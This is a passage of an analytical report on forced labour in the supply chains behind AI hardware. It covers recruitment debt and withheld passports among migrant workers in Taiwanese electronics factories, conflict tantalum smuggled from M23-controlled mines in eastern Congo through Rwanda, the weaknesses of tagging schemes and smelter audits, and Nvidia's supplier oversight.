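On 27 November 2024, two months after Zenz published his analysis, Volkswagen announced that it was leaving Xinjiang. Volkswagen and SAIC agreed to sell the plant to a vehicle-testing company owned by the Shanghai government, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Volkswagen confirms plans to sell Xinjiang plant & two test tracks* (2024). Volkswagen cited "economic reasons", saying that demand for combustion-engine cars was falling and that there was no business case for the site.

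Human Rights Watch (2024) instead attributes the sale to sustained global pressure. The economic argument is believable, but it had been almost as strong since 2019, when the plant stopped building cars, and Volkswagen kept the plant for five more years. Pressure therefore probably affected the timing. The sale ended Volkswagen's role in the plant without establishing whether anyone there had been coerced. The site now belongs to a state-owned company that has much less reason to invite foreign auditors.

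## Migrant workers in Taiwan's electronics factories: debt and withheld documents

Debts, brokers and immigration rules bind migrant workers to factory jobs in Taiwan, but no government programme forces them into the work. An investigator can meet a worker in private on a day off, whereas Volkswagen's auditors in Urumqi couldn't safely ask workers whether the state had sent them. This makes the coercion in Taiwan easier to find, provided somebody talks to the workers. It is also easier to undo, because an employer can reimburse them.

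In October 2024 Taiwanese businesses employed more than 800,000 people from Vietnam, the Philippines, Indonesia and Thailand, nearly two-thirds of them in manufacturing, according to Transparentem's *The Price of Work*. Vietnamese workers were the largest group in the factories.

### How a worker becomes tied to one factory

The debt usually begins in the worker's home country, where a recruiter charges for the job. In a 2021 ILO survey of 275 Vietnamese workers who had returned from Taiwan, they had paid an average of $5,760, or about two and a half years of Vietnam's minimum wage. Few people seeking factory work abroad have that much money, so they borrow it. Ketagalan Media's *Why is Taiwan considered a high risk of forced labor* (2025) reports that interest rates sometimes exceed 40%.

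On arrival, many migrant workers sign a contract with a Taiwanese broker without fully understanding their rights. The broker typically charges another $50 to $60 a month. Several workers told Transparentem that the charge was unreasonable, and one reported getting nothing in return.

According to JURIST's *Taiwan dispatch* (2026), migrant factory, fishing and care workers in Taiwan can change employers during a contract only in narrow circumstances, such as the employer's death or the factory's closure. They can also move when their contracts end, but Transparentem finds that they have few practical opportunities to do so. The limit on changing employers mid-contract doesn't apply to foreign managers or teachers. In July 2023 the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, recommended gradually easing the rules.

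Some employers also keep workers' passports or part of their pay. Workers can't easily go home without a passport, and they have a reason to stay on good terms with a company that holds their savings.

Many people borrow to work abroad, repay the money and end up better off. Whether the debt traps a worker depends largely on its size relative to her pay.

### One worker's budget

The budget below is for a plausible but hypothetical Vietnamese worker who borrows $5,500, and it combines figures from two factories. Five people at an air-conditioner factory in Taiwan told Transparentem they had paid about that much, and three of them needed around 18 months to clear the debt. At Gianta, an electronics manufacturer, workers put $94 a month into a company savings account. Transparentem reports that this was 12% of base pay, which implies a base wage of about $780.

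| Each month | Interest-free loan | Loan at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay | $780 | $780 |
| Broker's charge | −$55 | −$55 |
| Company savings account | −$94 | −$94 |
| Repayment over 18 months | −$306 | −$411 |
| Left over | $325 | $220 |

The worker has to use the amount in the last row to pay for food, any dormitory charge, taxes and whatever she sends to her family. If she could afford only the smaller instalment on the expensive loan, she would need 28 months to repay it, most of a three-year contract.

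If she wants to leave after six months, she still owes about $3,670, even without interest. That is roughly 19 months of the Vietnamese minimum wage. The company also holds $564 of her savings.

She can also work longer hours. KnowTheChain interviewed 29 migrant workers at 16 Taiwanese electronics facilities for its 2025 study of technology companies, and all but two worked overtime. More than half said their overtime was fixed or that they worked it every week or month. The most anyone reported was 128 hours of overtime in a month, equivalent to a 72-hour working week. Several workers said they took as many hours as the employer would give them.

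KnowTheChain offers two explanations for the long hours: factories and their customers have come to rely on them, and workers who paid high recruitment fees need the extra money. Both are plausible but hard to separate, because a worker in debt may want the overtime and also be afraid to refuse it.

The sample averages fewer than two workers per facility, so it is good evidence that heavy overtime occurs at many sites, but not of how common overtime is at any one of them. KnowTheChain's briefing doesn't name the factories or include a reply from them. Among their potential customers, only Cisco and Sony had disclosed even limited steps towards buying more responsibly. Cisco said it had extended its forecasts from less than a year to 24 months and built up stocks of materials, which should help suppliers avoid sudden rushes.

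### Chip plants, parts makers and server assemblers

The electronics industry includes very different workplaces, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

GoodElectronics' *Exploitation of migrant workers persists in Taiwan's semiconductor industry* summarises reporting by the Filipino journalist Michael Beltran on chip plants, where brokers oversee migrants' work assignments and housing. Workers, most of them Filipino, said brokers overcharged them for essential services, ignored their complaints and, in some cases, made them pay bribes. These accounts are evidence that the broker system causes abuse in the chip sector, but not that it does so at every plant.

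The best evidence is about component makers. In 2024 Transparentem interviewed two Vietnamese workers at Hantic, which makes precision drill bits for the electronics industry. Each had paid more than $5,000 for the job, plus a $500 deposit they expected to get back when they went home.

At Gianta it interviewed 12 workers, all of whom had paid between $5,000 and $6,600 and gone into debt. All 12 said the factory held their passports, and one said it had refused to give hers back when she asked. Between 40 and 50 people slept in one dormitory room. A notice in Vietnamese, dated 28 March 2024, limited Vietnamese employees to two hours outside after work. Another notice listed the fines for production mistakes.

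The workers' accounts match several of the ILO's indicators of forced labour, and the notices support them. Together they are much stronger evidence of forced labour than recruitment fees alone would be, though they don't amount to a court's finding.

The evidence is weaker for companies that assemble servers. Neither KnowTheChain's briefing nor Transparentem's 2024 investigation identifies a server assembler where migrants were in debt. The risk is real, because the same brokers and immigration rules apply to any assembler that hires migrants in Taiwan, but that doesn't show that migrants at a particular factory were in debt.

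Gianta has the closest link to AI hardware. Its workers photographed motherboards labelled with the names of Amazon and Annapurna Labs, the subsidiary that designs Amazon's AI chips. Annapurna also designs other hardware, so the boards may not have been for AI servers.

These practices have continued. Between November 2025 and June 2026, Transparentem interviewed 24 migrants at seven manufacturers of electronics, cars and pumps. It again found high recruitment fees, which most workers had borrowed to pay.

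### Who finds the debt

The Responsible Business Alliance (RBA), an association of large electronics companies and their suppliers, runs the industry's main system of factory audits. Its code of conduct forbids factories from keeping workers' identity documents or making workers pay for their jobs, and requires factories to repay any fees workers have paid. Outside auditors check compliance, usually on an announced visit.

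The code's written rules cover the worst of what the workers at Gianta described. An auditor could have found much of it by reading the notices, looking at the dormitory and asking where the passports were. Recruitment fees are harder to find. Heinkel's accounts included the fee for every prisoner it hired, but a Taiwanese factory's books may not record what a worker paid a recruiter in Vietnam. The worker may not have a receipt either, so the auditor has to rely on interviews.

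Such audits can also miss a factory altogether. Buyers concentrate their audits on direct suppliers, and Gianta was at least one step further down Amazon's supply chain. Transparentem's account mentions no earlier audit at any of the four manufacturers it investigated in 2024.

Hotlines let workers report problems even if nobody visits their factory. Taiwan's government runs one in several languages, and some companies have their own. But Transparentem notes that workers who protest often face threats of being sent home. A worker who still owes $3,670 has good reason not to call, especially about a broker's monthly charge that Taiwanese law allows.

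A union would be present all year and could report problems and bargain over repayment. However, many of the workers interviewed by the journalist Peter Bengtsen and his team described obstacles to organising, according to GoodElectronics' *Report urges action against forced labor risks in Taiwan's electronics sector*.

Journalists and outside investigators have produced the most detailed public evidence. *Speed Up!* (Bengtsen, 2025) collects factory cases based on about 200 interviews. Bengtsen notes that almost none of these cases had previously reached an international audience, although Taiwanese groups had campaigned against recruitment fees for decades. He estimates that his investigations led to $5 million in repayments and saved other workers $2 million in fees.

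The method is slow. In the investigations described here, Bengtsen, Transparentem and KnowTheChain together interviewed fewer than 400 people, while more than 500,000 migrants work in Taiwanese manufacturing. They didn't choose the interviewees at random, so nobody can use the interviews to calculate how many workers are in debt bondage.

Customs officers can impose a much heavier penalty, but they depend on this sort of evidence, which journalists can gather. In September 2025 the United States issued a withhold release order against bicycles, parts and accessories that Giant, a large bicycle maker, produced in Taiwan. Taipei Times' *Taiwan to tighten review of forced labor-linked imports* (2026) reports that customs cited withheld wages, excessive overtime and abusive working and living conditions. Bengtsen had published his report on the bicycle, car and electronics industries six months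 earlier, though the timing doesn't prove that his work led to the order.

Private interviews by outsiders seem to work best against recruitment debt, followed by pressure from a customer or government. Responsible Business Alliance (RBA) audits could do more if auditors interviewed workers away from the factory and if buyers extended the audits beyond their direct suppliers.

### How workers got their money back

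The clearest case of repayment was at the air-conditioner factory, a joint venture owned 60% by the American company Johnson Controls and 40% by Hitachi. Transparentem sent its findings to the companies in 2024. Within three months, the companies reported that Johnson Controls had reimbursed all current workers, and they later repaid several former ones.

The companies based the payments on the highest fee that any worker reported and didn't ask for receipts. They also refunded the monthly broker charges and told the broker to stop collecting them. Vietnamese workers said they had received between $8,300 and $12,000 each.

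Transparentem estimates that one buyer had repaid about $1.5 million in total. It doesn't name the buyer there, but Johnson Controls is the only one whose completed repayment it describes, and the sum is plausible for a factory with 320 to 380 migrant workers.

The companies acted after outsiders gave them evidence, without a court or customs order forcing the repayment. Because they owned the factory, they could order the change themselves. Most electronics brands don't own their suppliers, so Gianta is the more typical case.

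In October 2024 Gianta said it had lifted the curfew, that managers would stop fining workers for mistakes and that it would renovate the dormitory within a year. It admitted that workers had paid recruitment fees and that it held their passports, but refused to deal with either problem. By January 2025 its direct customer, Accton Technology, had reported that Gianta had agreed to repay the fees in full and let workers keep their passports. Workers confirmed that they had their passports and could withdraw their savings, but Gianta had not yet repaid the fees.

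Amazon's response shows how easily a buyer's own search can fail. In December 2024 it told Transparentem that it had investigated and couldn't confirm any connection to Gianta, although workers at the factory could see the customer's name on the product. It looked again after hearing about the workers' photographs of the motherboards, and on 6 February 2025 it confirmed that Accton, which bought from Gianta, provided "support" to Annapurna Labs.

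A buyer can also make things worse for workers by dropping a supplier. KnowTheChain describes a 2024 complaint alleging that Panasonic and Sony harmed workers at a supplier by ending their business with it after reports of widespread unpaid wages. Workers who are owed wages need the factory to stay in business or a buyer to pay them instead.

Repayment can work on a larger scale. Transparentem's *On the Mend* (2026) reports that suppliers and buyers in Taiwan's textile industry are due to return almost $6 million in recruitment fees and had paid more than $4 million by July 2026. The industry association now recommends that factories pay all recruitment costs.

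### The American tariffs and Taiwan's import controls

In 2026 the United States began to penalise trading partners for weak forced-labour laws. On 12 March it opened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against unreasonable foreign practices that burden American commerce. In June the US Trade Representative concluded that 60 economies had failed to ban imports made with forced labour or to enforce such a ban. It proposed an extra tariff of 10% for 14 of them, including Taiwan, and 12.5% for the other 46. The tariffs took effect in late July.

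The finding concerned these economies' imports, so a government could meet the main demand by blocking foreign goods made with forced labour while factories in its own country continued to hold workers' passports.

On 3 August, California, Arizona and 23 other states challenged the tariffs in the US Court of International Trade. They argue that the president is trying for a third time to impose illegal tariffs on nearly the whole world, now using a law meant to combat forced labour (Law360's *25 States Sue Trump Over 3rd Round Of Global Tariffs*). A small spice importer and a small watch importer also argue that the administration never properly established a case against the dozens of countries involved (News From The States' *Trump used impossible foreign labor standards as tariff workaround, small businesses say* (2026)). Applying two rates to 60 economies looks more like a general tariff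 than a response to each country's laws, but the judges have to decide whether the statute allows it.

The court heard arguments on 30 September. Law360's *Forced Labor Tariff Lacks Justification, Biz Group Tells Court* reports that in October a coalition of small businesses again urged the court to find the tariffs unlawful, saying that the government's report didn't meet the legal requirements. The court appears not to have ruled by early December. Hindustan Times' *Trump’s Tariffs Put a Spotlight on Forced Labor. It Isn’t Going Away* (2026) reports that other countries have been tightening their laws despite the challenge.

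Taiwan approved its own import controls on 29 July, partly to meet trade commitments to the United States, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan launches mechanism to block imports tied to forced labor* (2026). A government press release, 中央社訊息平台's *落實人權保障與負責任供應鏈 跨部會聯手防堵強迫勞動貨品輸入* (2026), sets out the procedure. The economics ministry receives information from cooperating countries about goods they have linked to forced labour and passes it to the labour ministry. A committee co-chaired by the two ministries then decides whether to bar a specific producer's goods. Customs officers enforce any ban at the border, including at bonded zones and free-trade ports.

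This could affect AI hardware. If the committee adopted the American finding on Hunan Aihua, for instance, Taiwanese factories could no longer import its capacitors for power supplies. But the procedure starts with another country's finding, so Taiwan may be slow to act on a producer that no partner has investigated. The procedure also does not help Vietnamese workers in Taiwanese factories.

### What has changed for workers in Taiwan

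Taiwan's reforms for its own migrant workers also owe a lot to trade pressure, but they began before the tariff investigation. On 13 February 2026 the government published guidance for companies on preventing forced labour. On 9 April it put forward a bill to completely ban employers from withholding workers' identity documents or property, according to 王 (2026), in *回應美方301條款調查 行政院：將以貿易法限制強迫勞動貨品輸入*. A complete ban is important because an indebted worker who agrees in writing to hand over her passport may have had little choice. The bill was still awaiting the legislature's approval in June.

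Recruitment fees are the larger problem. In its 2026 trade agreement with the United States, Taiwan promised to ban fees charged to migrant workers in manufacturing and fishing within three years of the agreement taking effect, which means 2029 at the earliest. The Taiwan Employers Association's petition against the ban gathered nearly 6,000 signatures (李, *回應「反對移工零付費」連署遇休息日逾期挨批 勞動部針對連署六點給出回應*, 2026). The labour ministry refused to halt the plan, saying the agreement required the ban (Focus Taiwan, *MOL stands by ban on migrant-paid recruitment fees despite petition*, 2026).

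Employers mostly want to know what they will have to pay. A rumour put the cost at up to NT$190,000 per worker from next year. *移工零付費雇主付多少？* (李, 2026) reports that the labour minister, Hung Sun-han, said in November that this figure had never existed and that his ministry was still settling the scope of the fees with workers' home countries. At the exchange rate Transparentem used, the rumoured NT$190,000 is about $6,000, close to what workers at Gianta said they had paid out of much smaller incomes.

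三立新聞網's *移工雇主集體陳抗！勞動部回應了* (2026) reports that the ministry has promised manufacturers advice and tax relief. By early November, the ministry had held more than 78 briefings for businesses. On 24 November, it was still planning to set up an advisory team and make overseas recruitment charges more transparent, according to 三立新聞網's *失聯移工降至8.8萬人 勞動部再出手打擊非法仲介* (2026).

As of December 2026, the ban on fees is a commitment with a distant deadline. Even after it takes effect, it will be difficult to enforce, because Taiwan's inspectors have no authority over a recruiter in Vietnam who asks for cash. They can inspect Taiwanese factories and brokers, and could require employers to repay any worker who was charged. That would give factories a reason to find out what their recruits had paid before arriving.

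## Tantalum from eastern Congo: tracing a mineral to the mine

Tantalum is used in capacitors because it can store a lot of charge in a very small part. It comes from coltan, an ore that people in the Democratic Republic of Congo and neighbouring Rwanda largely dig by hand. The two countries produce about 60% of the world's tantalum, according to *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at ‘unprecedented levels’, UN says*. A factory in Taiwan can ask its own workers what they paid a recruiter, but a company that buys tantalum has nobody comparable to ask, because the ore may have passed through a rebel checkpoint, a smuggler, an exporter, a trading house and a smelter before it reached a capacitor.

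Some of the richest deposits are around Rubaya, a town in Congo's North Kivu province. Mines there supply about 15% of the world's tantalum. *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026), a year-long investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, is the most detailed public account of where this ore goes. It draws on trade data and interviews with more than 70 people, including smugglers. Several of the companies it names dispute its findings.

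### Who controls the mines

M23, a rebel movement backed by Rwanda's army, took the main roads around Rubaya in late 2023 and the mines by April 2024. The UN's *Final report of the Group of Experts* on the DRC (2025) describes M23 and Rwandan troops gaining much more territory after that. By the end of 2025, M23 also controlled nearly half the coltan output of neighbouring South Kivu, according to the UN (2025).

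In their latest report, from June 2026, the experts describe M23 as a political and military organisation with its own administration and long-term aims, according to Radio Okapi's *RDC : l’ONU décrit l’AFC/M23 comme un mouvement politico-militaire* (2026). M23 had already set up courts, issued visas and rewritten land laws. Newsday reports that the experts also found that all sides were violating the peace agreement of December 2025.

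M23 taxes the ore. A trader told Global Witness that he paid $4 a kilo to M23 and $3 to the Rwandan government. UN experts estimate that M23 has made about $800,000 a month from Rubaya's coltan since May 2024, and that more than 120 tonnes a month crossed into Rwanda between May and October that year. At $4 a kilo, 120 tonnes would bring in only $480,000, so M23 presumably collects other charges, such as those on the miners' production.

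The amount of smuggling is uncertain. Reuters' *Congo rebels muddy minerals market with illegal Rwanda exports, says UN report* (2025) gives the experts' figure for 2024 as at least 150 tonnes, probably the minimum they could document. The higher rate of 120 tonnes a month would amount to 1,440 tonnes a year, about half of the 2,900 tonnes of coltan that other countries reported importing from Rwanda in 2024.

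In *Violence for Sale*, Behalal (2026) calls coltan Rwanda's "de facto reward" in the conflict. Rwanda's government rejects such accounts. Its spokesperson said the experts' 2025 report misrepresented the country's security concerns about Hutu rebel groups, according to Miningmx's *UN names Rwandan firm in Congo mineral trafficking*.

### What is known about forced labour

The clearest early evidence of forced labour comes from road work. According to Reuters, the UN experts found that M23 forced people to widen the roads used to transport the ore. This work would hardly qualify as one of the minor communal services that Convention No. 29 exempts from its definition of forced labour, since its purpose was to help an armed group export minerals. The experts also found that M23 doubled the diggers' wages, which suggests that it relied at least partly on pay in the pits.

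A source who works in the Rubaya mines told Global Witness that anyone who defied M23's orders would be beaten and fined. This is evidence of a threat, but it doesn't show whether the miners could leave. The evidence became stronger in September 2026, when Amnesty International reported forced labour and forced recruitment of miners in M23's mining areas in both provinces, along with torture and summary executions (Radio Okapi's *Amnesty dénonce des exactions du M23 contre des mineurs dans l’Est* (2026)). Amnesty's findings cover gold as well as coltan mining, and don't show what share of Rubaya's miners are coerced.

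The term "conflict mineral" tends to blur forced labour with child labour, dangerous work and the use of the tax to finance a war. Global Witness received evidence of children working at Rubaya. At least four deadly landslides have hit the mines since M23 took over, and landslides there have killed hundreds of people, according to allAfrica (2026).

The designers of the checks on tantalum mainly wanted to stop minerals from financing armed groups. A check that did this perfectly could still miss forced labour at a mine with no armed group nearby.

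### From the pit to the circuit board

Motorbikes and cars carry the coltan from Rubaya towards Goma, the provincial capital. At checkpoints, traders show M23 fighters a receipt for the tax. Smugglers used to cross the border at night in remote places. Since M23 captured Goma in January 2025, much of the ore has gone openly through the city's main border post, where Global Witness saw Rwandan officials recording coltan from Congo.

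Accurate records of origin therefore exist for the first part of the journey. M23 has tax receipts, and Rwandan officials have border records. An employee of the exporter Kanzamin said the company had set up a small laboratory in Rubaya to test the ore. But a capacitor maker abroad sees only the paperwork added later, in Rwanda.

Traders take most of the ore to Kigali, Rwanda's capital, and often mix it with Rwandan coltan. Seven exporters handled almost 85% of Rwanda's coltan between January 2023 and September 2025, and Global Witness concludes that at least five of them bought ore from Rubaya. The coltan then goes by road to ports in Tanzania or Kenya. Trading houses in places such as Dubai, Hong Kong and Luxembourg buy most of it and sell it to smelters, mainly in China.

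One of the better-documented routes runs through African Panther Resources, an exporter in Kigali. Five traders told Global Witness they had sold coltan from Rubaya to the company. Traxys, a large Luxembourg trading company, bought nearly all of African Panther's coltan until March 2025. Customs data show that Traxys shipped coltan through Tanzania to the Chinese smelter Jiujiang Tanbre in August and September 2024, though Global Witness says only that this coltan was "possibly" bought in Rwanda. Traxys denies buying conflict coltan. It says its ore came from specific Rwandan mines and had a different mineral make-up from Congolese ore, and that it stopped buying tantalum from Rwanda in May 2025.

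About five companies, including Kemet, Vishay and Kyocera AVX, dominate the market for tantalum capacitors. They sell to the makers of circuit boards and power supplies. Nvidia and Amazon are among the companies whose reports list smelters that Global Witness links to the conflict.

The evidence gets weaker at each step. Global Witness found shipments from another Chinese smelter, Ningxia Orient, to Samsung and Panasonic plants in the Philippines, and considers this tantalum "likely affected by conflict". But its case against Ningxia Orient relies heavily on one supplier, Sunrise Metal Company, which offered to buy coltan from a researcher posing as a trader from Rubaya. The offer is damning, but it doesn't prove that Sunrise had bought conflict minerals before, and elsewhere Global Witness says only that it suspects Sunrise of doing so.

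### Tags on bags

ITSCI, a scheme that began in 2010, is supposed to make each bag of ore traceable to its mine. Rwandan state agents attach a numbered tag to each bag, and ITSCI uses the numbers to follow the ore towards export. It also investigates reports of fraud. ITSCI stopped tagging at Rubaya in December 2023, so any tagged ore mined there since then is falsely labelled.

Four smugglers told Global Witness that exporters' coltan from Rubaya received ITSCI tags. One said the exporting company itself attached the tags in Kigali. Another said he could phone the Rwandan mining authorities and they would bring as many as he needed. A genuine tag may therefore have false information attached to it.

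In its reply, ITSCI (2026) says it limits the tags that state agents receive, distributing them every two weeks based on what each mine could plausibly produce. In 2025 it recorded 184 incidents involving implausible production or misused tags, 44 of them high-risk. It has also suspended several exporters. ITSCI objects that Global Witness does not tie any specific shipment to conflict financing. This is a fair criticism of the claims about particular smelters, but it applies much less to the smugglers' accounts of how tags are misused.

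The two sides also disagree about the trade figures. ITSCI questions the UN's estimate that 120 tonnes of coltan were smuggled each month. Eight months at that rate would come to 960 tonnes, but the coltan ITSCI tagged in Rwanda rose by only about 300 tonnes in 2024. Global Witness answers that smuggling was already high before M23 took the mines, so ore from those mines could have replaced ore that was already being smuggled.

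The figures have since diverged. ITSCI later reported that its tagged coltan exports fell by 13% in 2025, to 2,038 tonnes, while other countries' coltan imports from Rwanda rose by 12%. It argues that the increase in smuggling therefore can't have gone through its system. This is decent evidence about the increase, but a constant or falling number of tagged bags could still contain more smuggled ore and less Rwandan ore. ITSCI also says it is no longer the dominant scheme in Rwanda, which is true for tin and tungsten, but it still covered roughly three-quarters of official coltan exports in 2025.

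Suspended companies can often keep trading. ITSCI suspended African Panther in March 2025 and readmitted it three months later. Traxys began buying from a new supplier, Rani Mining, within about three weeks of the suspension. When ITSCI suspended Sunrise, a company at the same address began exporting to three of Sunrise's former customers. Another exporter, Philbert Trading Minerals, joined a rival scheme called Better Mining in the month ITSCI suspended it. Better Mining denies tagging conflict coltan and says that Global Witness has not shown that any entered its system.

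Since May 2026 an independent non-profit organisation has run ITSCI, which remains suspended in the areas M23 controls.

### What a smelter audit checks

Hundreds of mines supply a few dozen smelters, so it makes sense to check the smelters. The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), an industry body, runs the leading audit, the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process (RMAP). Its auditors examine a smelter's purchasing policies, its supplier records and how it assesses risk, but they do not trace every bag of ore to the mine it came from.

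Global Witness identified eight smelters that processed most of Rwanda's coltan between 2023 and September 2025. All eight passed RMAP assessments in 2024 and 2025, though Global Witness believes at least four had probably processed conflict coltan. Audit reports for two of the smelters indicated that neither bought from high-risk areas, but trade data showed both buying Rwandan coltan.

RMI replied that ore can spend more than a year in a warehouse, so a shipment from 2024 might not come up for review until 2026. This could explain some of the mismatches, but RMI cited confidentiality when asked which shipment it meant. It also called "unfounded" the claim that its audits can't ensure smelters are conflict-free. But its 2017 standard, which ITSCI quotes, states that the process does not "determine that material at the auditee is conflict-free".

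Companies nevertheless rely on the audits. When Global Witness asked Samsung about its purchases from Ningxia Orient, Samsung said it had no concerns and referred to the smelter's RMI audit. The audit depends on the smelter's records, and those depend partly on tags in Rwanda, so everyone further down the chain can end up trusting one false tag.

### What the law requires

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires companies listed in the United States to investigate each year whether the tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold in their products came from Congo or its neighbours, and to report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The law doesn't ban conflict minerals, and ITSCI stresses that a company can comply without having a conflict-free supply chain.

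The duty is weaker in practice than Congress intended. An appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government could not force companies to declare that their products had not been found "conflict free". In 2017 SEC staff said they would not recommend action against companies that left out the report's more detailed section on due diligence. In June 2026 Global Witness was still calling on the United States to strengthen and enforce the law.

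The EU's conflict-minerals regulation, which has applied since January 2021, demands more but covers fewer companies. Importers of these ores and metals must carry out due diligence if they bring in more than a set amount each year. Companies that import finished capacitors or servers have no duties under the regulation. RMAP audits don't determine whether material is conflict-free. The EU nevertheless recognised the scheme in 2025, which lets importers rely on it to show that they meet their obligations, according to Global Witness.

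The American law requires companies to report on links to armed groups, so a company could comply without learning whether anyone had been forced to dig. The European regulation follows OECD guidance, which also covers forced labour and other serious abuses.

### Fifteen smuggled tonnes in a hundred

Suppose a smelter buys 100 tonnes of coltan, all tagged as coming from one Rwandan mine, but only 85 tonnes came from that mine and the other 15 came from Rubaya. The smelter has valid tag numbers, matching invoices and an export certificate for all 100 tonnes. An auditor who checks these records will find nothing wrong.

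A mass-balance check compares how much material goes in with how much comes out. A smelter's figures will balance even if some of its ore was smuggled, because smuggled ore yields metal too. The check would reveal a problem only if the smelter had bought ore without recording it.

The check is more useful at the mine. Suppose the mine can produce 120 tonnes a year but sells 100 tonnes to one smelter and 35 to another. The first smelter's auditor would find 100 tonnes plausible. Only someone who adds up both smelters' purchases would see that 15 tonnes are unexplained. Global Witness considers this a basic weakness of RMI's audits, since auditors usually don't know who else buys from a mine. Even the combined total of 135 tonnes might not reveal a problem. If engineers can estimate the mine's capacity only to within 20%, it could be anywhere from 96 to 144 tonnes.

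One way to check where coltan came from is to test the ore itself. Its minerals and trace elements vary between deposits, so a laboratory can compare them with samples from known mines. Germany's geological service developed such a test, called the analytical fingerprint, at a cost of millions of dollars.

If the smuggled ore arrives in separate bags, the laboratory doesn't have to test them all. If the purchase consists of 100 one-tonne lots, 15 of them smuggled from Rubaya, testing five lots at random gives a 56% chance of picking at least one smuggled lot. Testing ten gives 82%, and twenty gives 97%. These figures assume the test makes no mistakes. If it caught 95% of smuggled lots and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine ones, testing all 100 would produce about 14 correct alarms and four false ones. If only one of the 100 lots were smuggled, there would be about five false alarms for each correct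 one, and an accused exporter could reasonably ask for more evidence.

| Check | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Tags and invoices | 100 tonnes of Rwandan ore |
| Mass balance at the smelter | Nothing missing or added |
| Mass balance at the mine, one buyer | 100 tonnes, within the mine's capacity |
| Mass balance at the mine, all buyers | 15 tonnes too many, if the capacity estimate is good |
| Fingerprint of unmixed bags | Some bags do not match the mine |
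| Analysis of a capacitor | Tantalum |

Mixing makes the smuggled ore harder to detect. Global Witness saw one sample graded at over 41% tantalum, far above what is typical for Rwanda, and argues that the laboratory should have treated it as a warning sign. The laboratory declined to comment. If Rwandan ore averaged 30% tantalum, a bag of pure Rubaya ore at 41% would stand out, but a blend containing 15% Rubaya ore would be just under 32% tantalum. A laboratory that examines individual grains might still find the smuggled ones, though grains vary even within a single mine.

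After smelting, tantalum can't be traced to the mine it came from. The smelter uses heat and acid to remove the other elements that made the ore distinctive. Isotopes can't identify the mine either, because more than 99.9% of natural tantalum is the same isotope wherever it was mined. At the grades assumed here, the richer smuggled ore would supply about 19% of the metal, spread through the whole batch. The 100 tonnes would yield roughly 26 tonnes of tantalum before losses, enough for more than 80 million standard rack servers at 0.3 grams each.

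### How good is the fingerprint?

Global Witness describes the German test as broadly accepted and highly precise, but gives no error rate. It also reports that the test has never been used for its intended purpose, because Rwanda questioned its reliability and repeatedly refused to apply it, so there is no record of its accuracy on routine shipments from Rwanda. A blind trial, in which a laboratory tested bags of known origin labelled only with code numbers, would be a good way to answer Rwanda's objection.

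Companies use similar tests to defend themselves. The trading company Halcyon and its Congolese supplier SOGECOM both cited "geo-fingerprinting" when denying that they bought coltan from Rubaya in 2023, and Traxys made a similar argument about its Rwandan ore. Such results could be good evidence, but outsiders need to know who took the samples and which reference samples the laboratory used.

Even a perfect chemical fingerprint would show only where ore was mined. Ore dug at Rubaya in 2022, before M23 arrived, would have the same chemistry as ore dug there in 2025.

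The tomato paste tests in Britain had the same limit, but testers could still use samples bought in a shop. For tantalum, somebody has to take the sample before smelting, ideally before export.

### Leave or stay

Global Witness wants companies to stop buying Rwandan coltan until M23 leaves the Rubaya mines, unless they have directly checked the ore's origin and grade before export. ITSCI calls this blanket disengagement and says it would harm communities that depend on mining. ITSCI argues that, under the OECD guidance, companies should leave suppliers linked to armed groups but stay and press for change where they can reduce the risk.

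ITSCI and Global Witness both accept that guidance, but they disagree about whether a buyer can tell a clean Rwandan supplier from a dirty one. ITSCI thinks its incident reports and suspensions make this possible. Global Witness thinks it is almost impossible at present, and the evidence about tags mostly supports that view. But ITSCI is right that Rwanda mines its own coltan, and honest Rwandan miners would lose customers over a war they have no part in if buyers avoided the country's suppliers altogether.

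Leaving the region is also difficult. Apple told its suppliers that their smelters must suspend purchases from Congo and Rwanda, because it doubted that the industry's schemes could still work. Global Witness asked how Apple could avoid coltan from the region when smelters usually mix ore from different countries, but Apple did not answer. A company that claims to have left has to rely on the same smelter records as one that has stayed.

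It isn't clear how much a boycott would hurt M23. The group taxes coltan by weight, so it loses money only if less ore leaves Rubaya. If some buyers left and others bought their share at a discount, M23's income could stay the same while diggers and traders earned less. To reduce M23's income, a boycott would have to include the Chinese smelters that process most of Rwanda's coltan, or the capacitor makers would have to stop buying from those smelters.

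Governments have more options than individual buyers. The UN Security Council has extended its sanctions on armed groups in Congo until July 2027 (UN, 2026). According to Africa Confidential, President Félix Tshisekedi used Congo's presidency of the Council in July 2026 to push for international rules against smuggled minerals.

Buyers could also take a middle course between leaving and staying by buying only from Rwandan mines that publish their output and let independent laboratories sample their ore. Global Witness asks for both measures. ITSCI objects that mine-level production is commercially confidential, but it could give the figures confidentially to an auditor who sees every smelter's purchases. That would make the missing 15 tonnes much easier to find, though someone would still have to ask the miners whether they were free to leave.

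## Nvidia: what a chip designer knows about its suppliers

Nvidia designs AI processors and the racks that hold them, but other companies make nearly all the parts. It therefore learns about the workers who make them mainly from audits, questionnaires and what its suppliers tell it. Its annual filings also draw on the smelter records that proved unreliable for Congolese tantalum.

Nvidia now influences more of the supply chain than it did when it mainly sold graphics cards. In its sustainability report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, Nvidia says it designs chips, racks, networking and cooling as one system. A company can't easily disclaim responsibility for a circuit board or cold plate that its own engineers helped to specify.

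### What Nvidia checks

Nvidia's written policies prohibit forced, bonded and indentured labour, as well as involuntary prison labour, as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US corporate human rights index Nvidia* (2025). Nvidia also belongs to the Responsible Business Alliance, whose code covers the worst practices that migrant workers in Taiwan described. It is harder to tell whether Nvidia would find out about a breach.

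Nvidia relies mainly on factory audits. According to its sustainability report, 93% of its "strategic suppliers" were audited in the past two years. That is a high rate, but it doesn't show what the auditors found. It also counts suppliers, not factories, and one supplier may run several plants. Nvidia has launched a new or upgraded AI platform every year since 2024, so an audit from 23 months ago may predate the factory's work on the current product.

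The figure also leaves out the suppliers' own suppliers. Suppose a company has 100 strategic suppliers and each buys from 20 others, with no overlap. Auditing 93 of the 100 would cover 93 of 2,100 companies, or about 4%. Real supply chains overlap, so the share would be higher, but a company could still report 93% without auditing any of its suppliers' suppliers.

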